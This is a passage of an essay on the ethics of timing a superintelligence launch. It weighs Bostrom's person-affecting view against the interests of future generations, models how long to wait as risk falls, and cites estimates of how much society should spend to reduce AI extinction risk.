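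Superintelligence probably offers much better odds than an elixir, which is a reason to take the present case more seriously. But the example still shows that a rule can look reasonable to each generation and be terrible for the ones that follow. Later generations can't vote or offer people alive now anything in return for being careful.

Bostrom answers that the person-affecting stance is only one part of ethics. He suggests a moral parliament, in which each plausible view gets some of the seats and none decides everything. He thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. His critics accept working out what follows from the person-affecting stance, but complain that he often states his conclusions without saying that they depend on it. The complaint is fair for his comparison with surgery, because he calls it the appropriate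 analogy for developing superintelligence without limiting that claim to people who count only the living.

How far a living person's interests conflict with those of future people also depends on her age. Suppose a launch would carry a 50% risk today or a 1% risk in seventy years. A fifty-five-year-old who thinks only of herself should accept the 50% risk, since she will almost certainly be dead in seventy years. A newborn in a rich country has roughly a three-in-four chance of living to seventy, so she would do better to wait, which puts her interests closer to those of people who don't yet exist than to those of the fifty-five-year-old.

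For many launch dates, the interests of living people and future generations don't conflict. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the average living person should want to wait about fourteen years, while Binder's model of humanity's survival gives a wait of about thirty-eight. Both groups gain from waiting until year fourteen, and both should want the launch after year thirty-eight. They disagree only about the twenty-four years in between, when the risk falls from 11% to about 1%.

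People who care mainly about future generations also have little reason to mind when the launch happens, unless the timing affects the risk. If a delay wouldn't make the launch any safer, about 62 million people would die during each year of waiting, with almost no effect on the future. The interests of the living should then settle the question, even if the living have only a few seats in the parliament. If a delay would make the launch much safer, their interests are a reason to do the safety work quickly and to pay for medicine that keeps people alive in the meantime.

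Self-interest is also a strong reason to spend money on safety. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, compares the risk from AI to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. He finds that people now alive should spend almost 16% of output each year to reduce it, even counting only their own selfish interests. With a 0.5% risk, the figure is about 8%. Spending very little makes sense mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Counting future generations would raise these figures. So would a better life for those who survive the transition, because everyone would then have more to lose if AI killed them.
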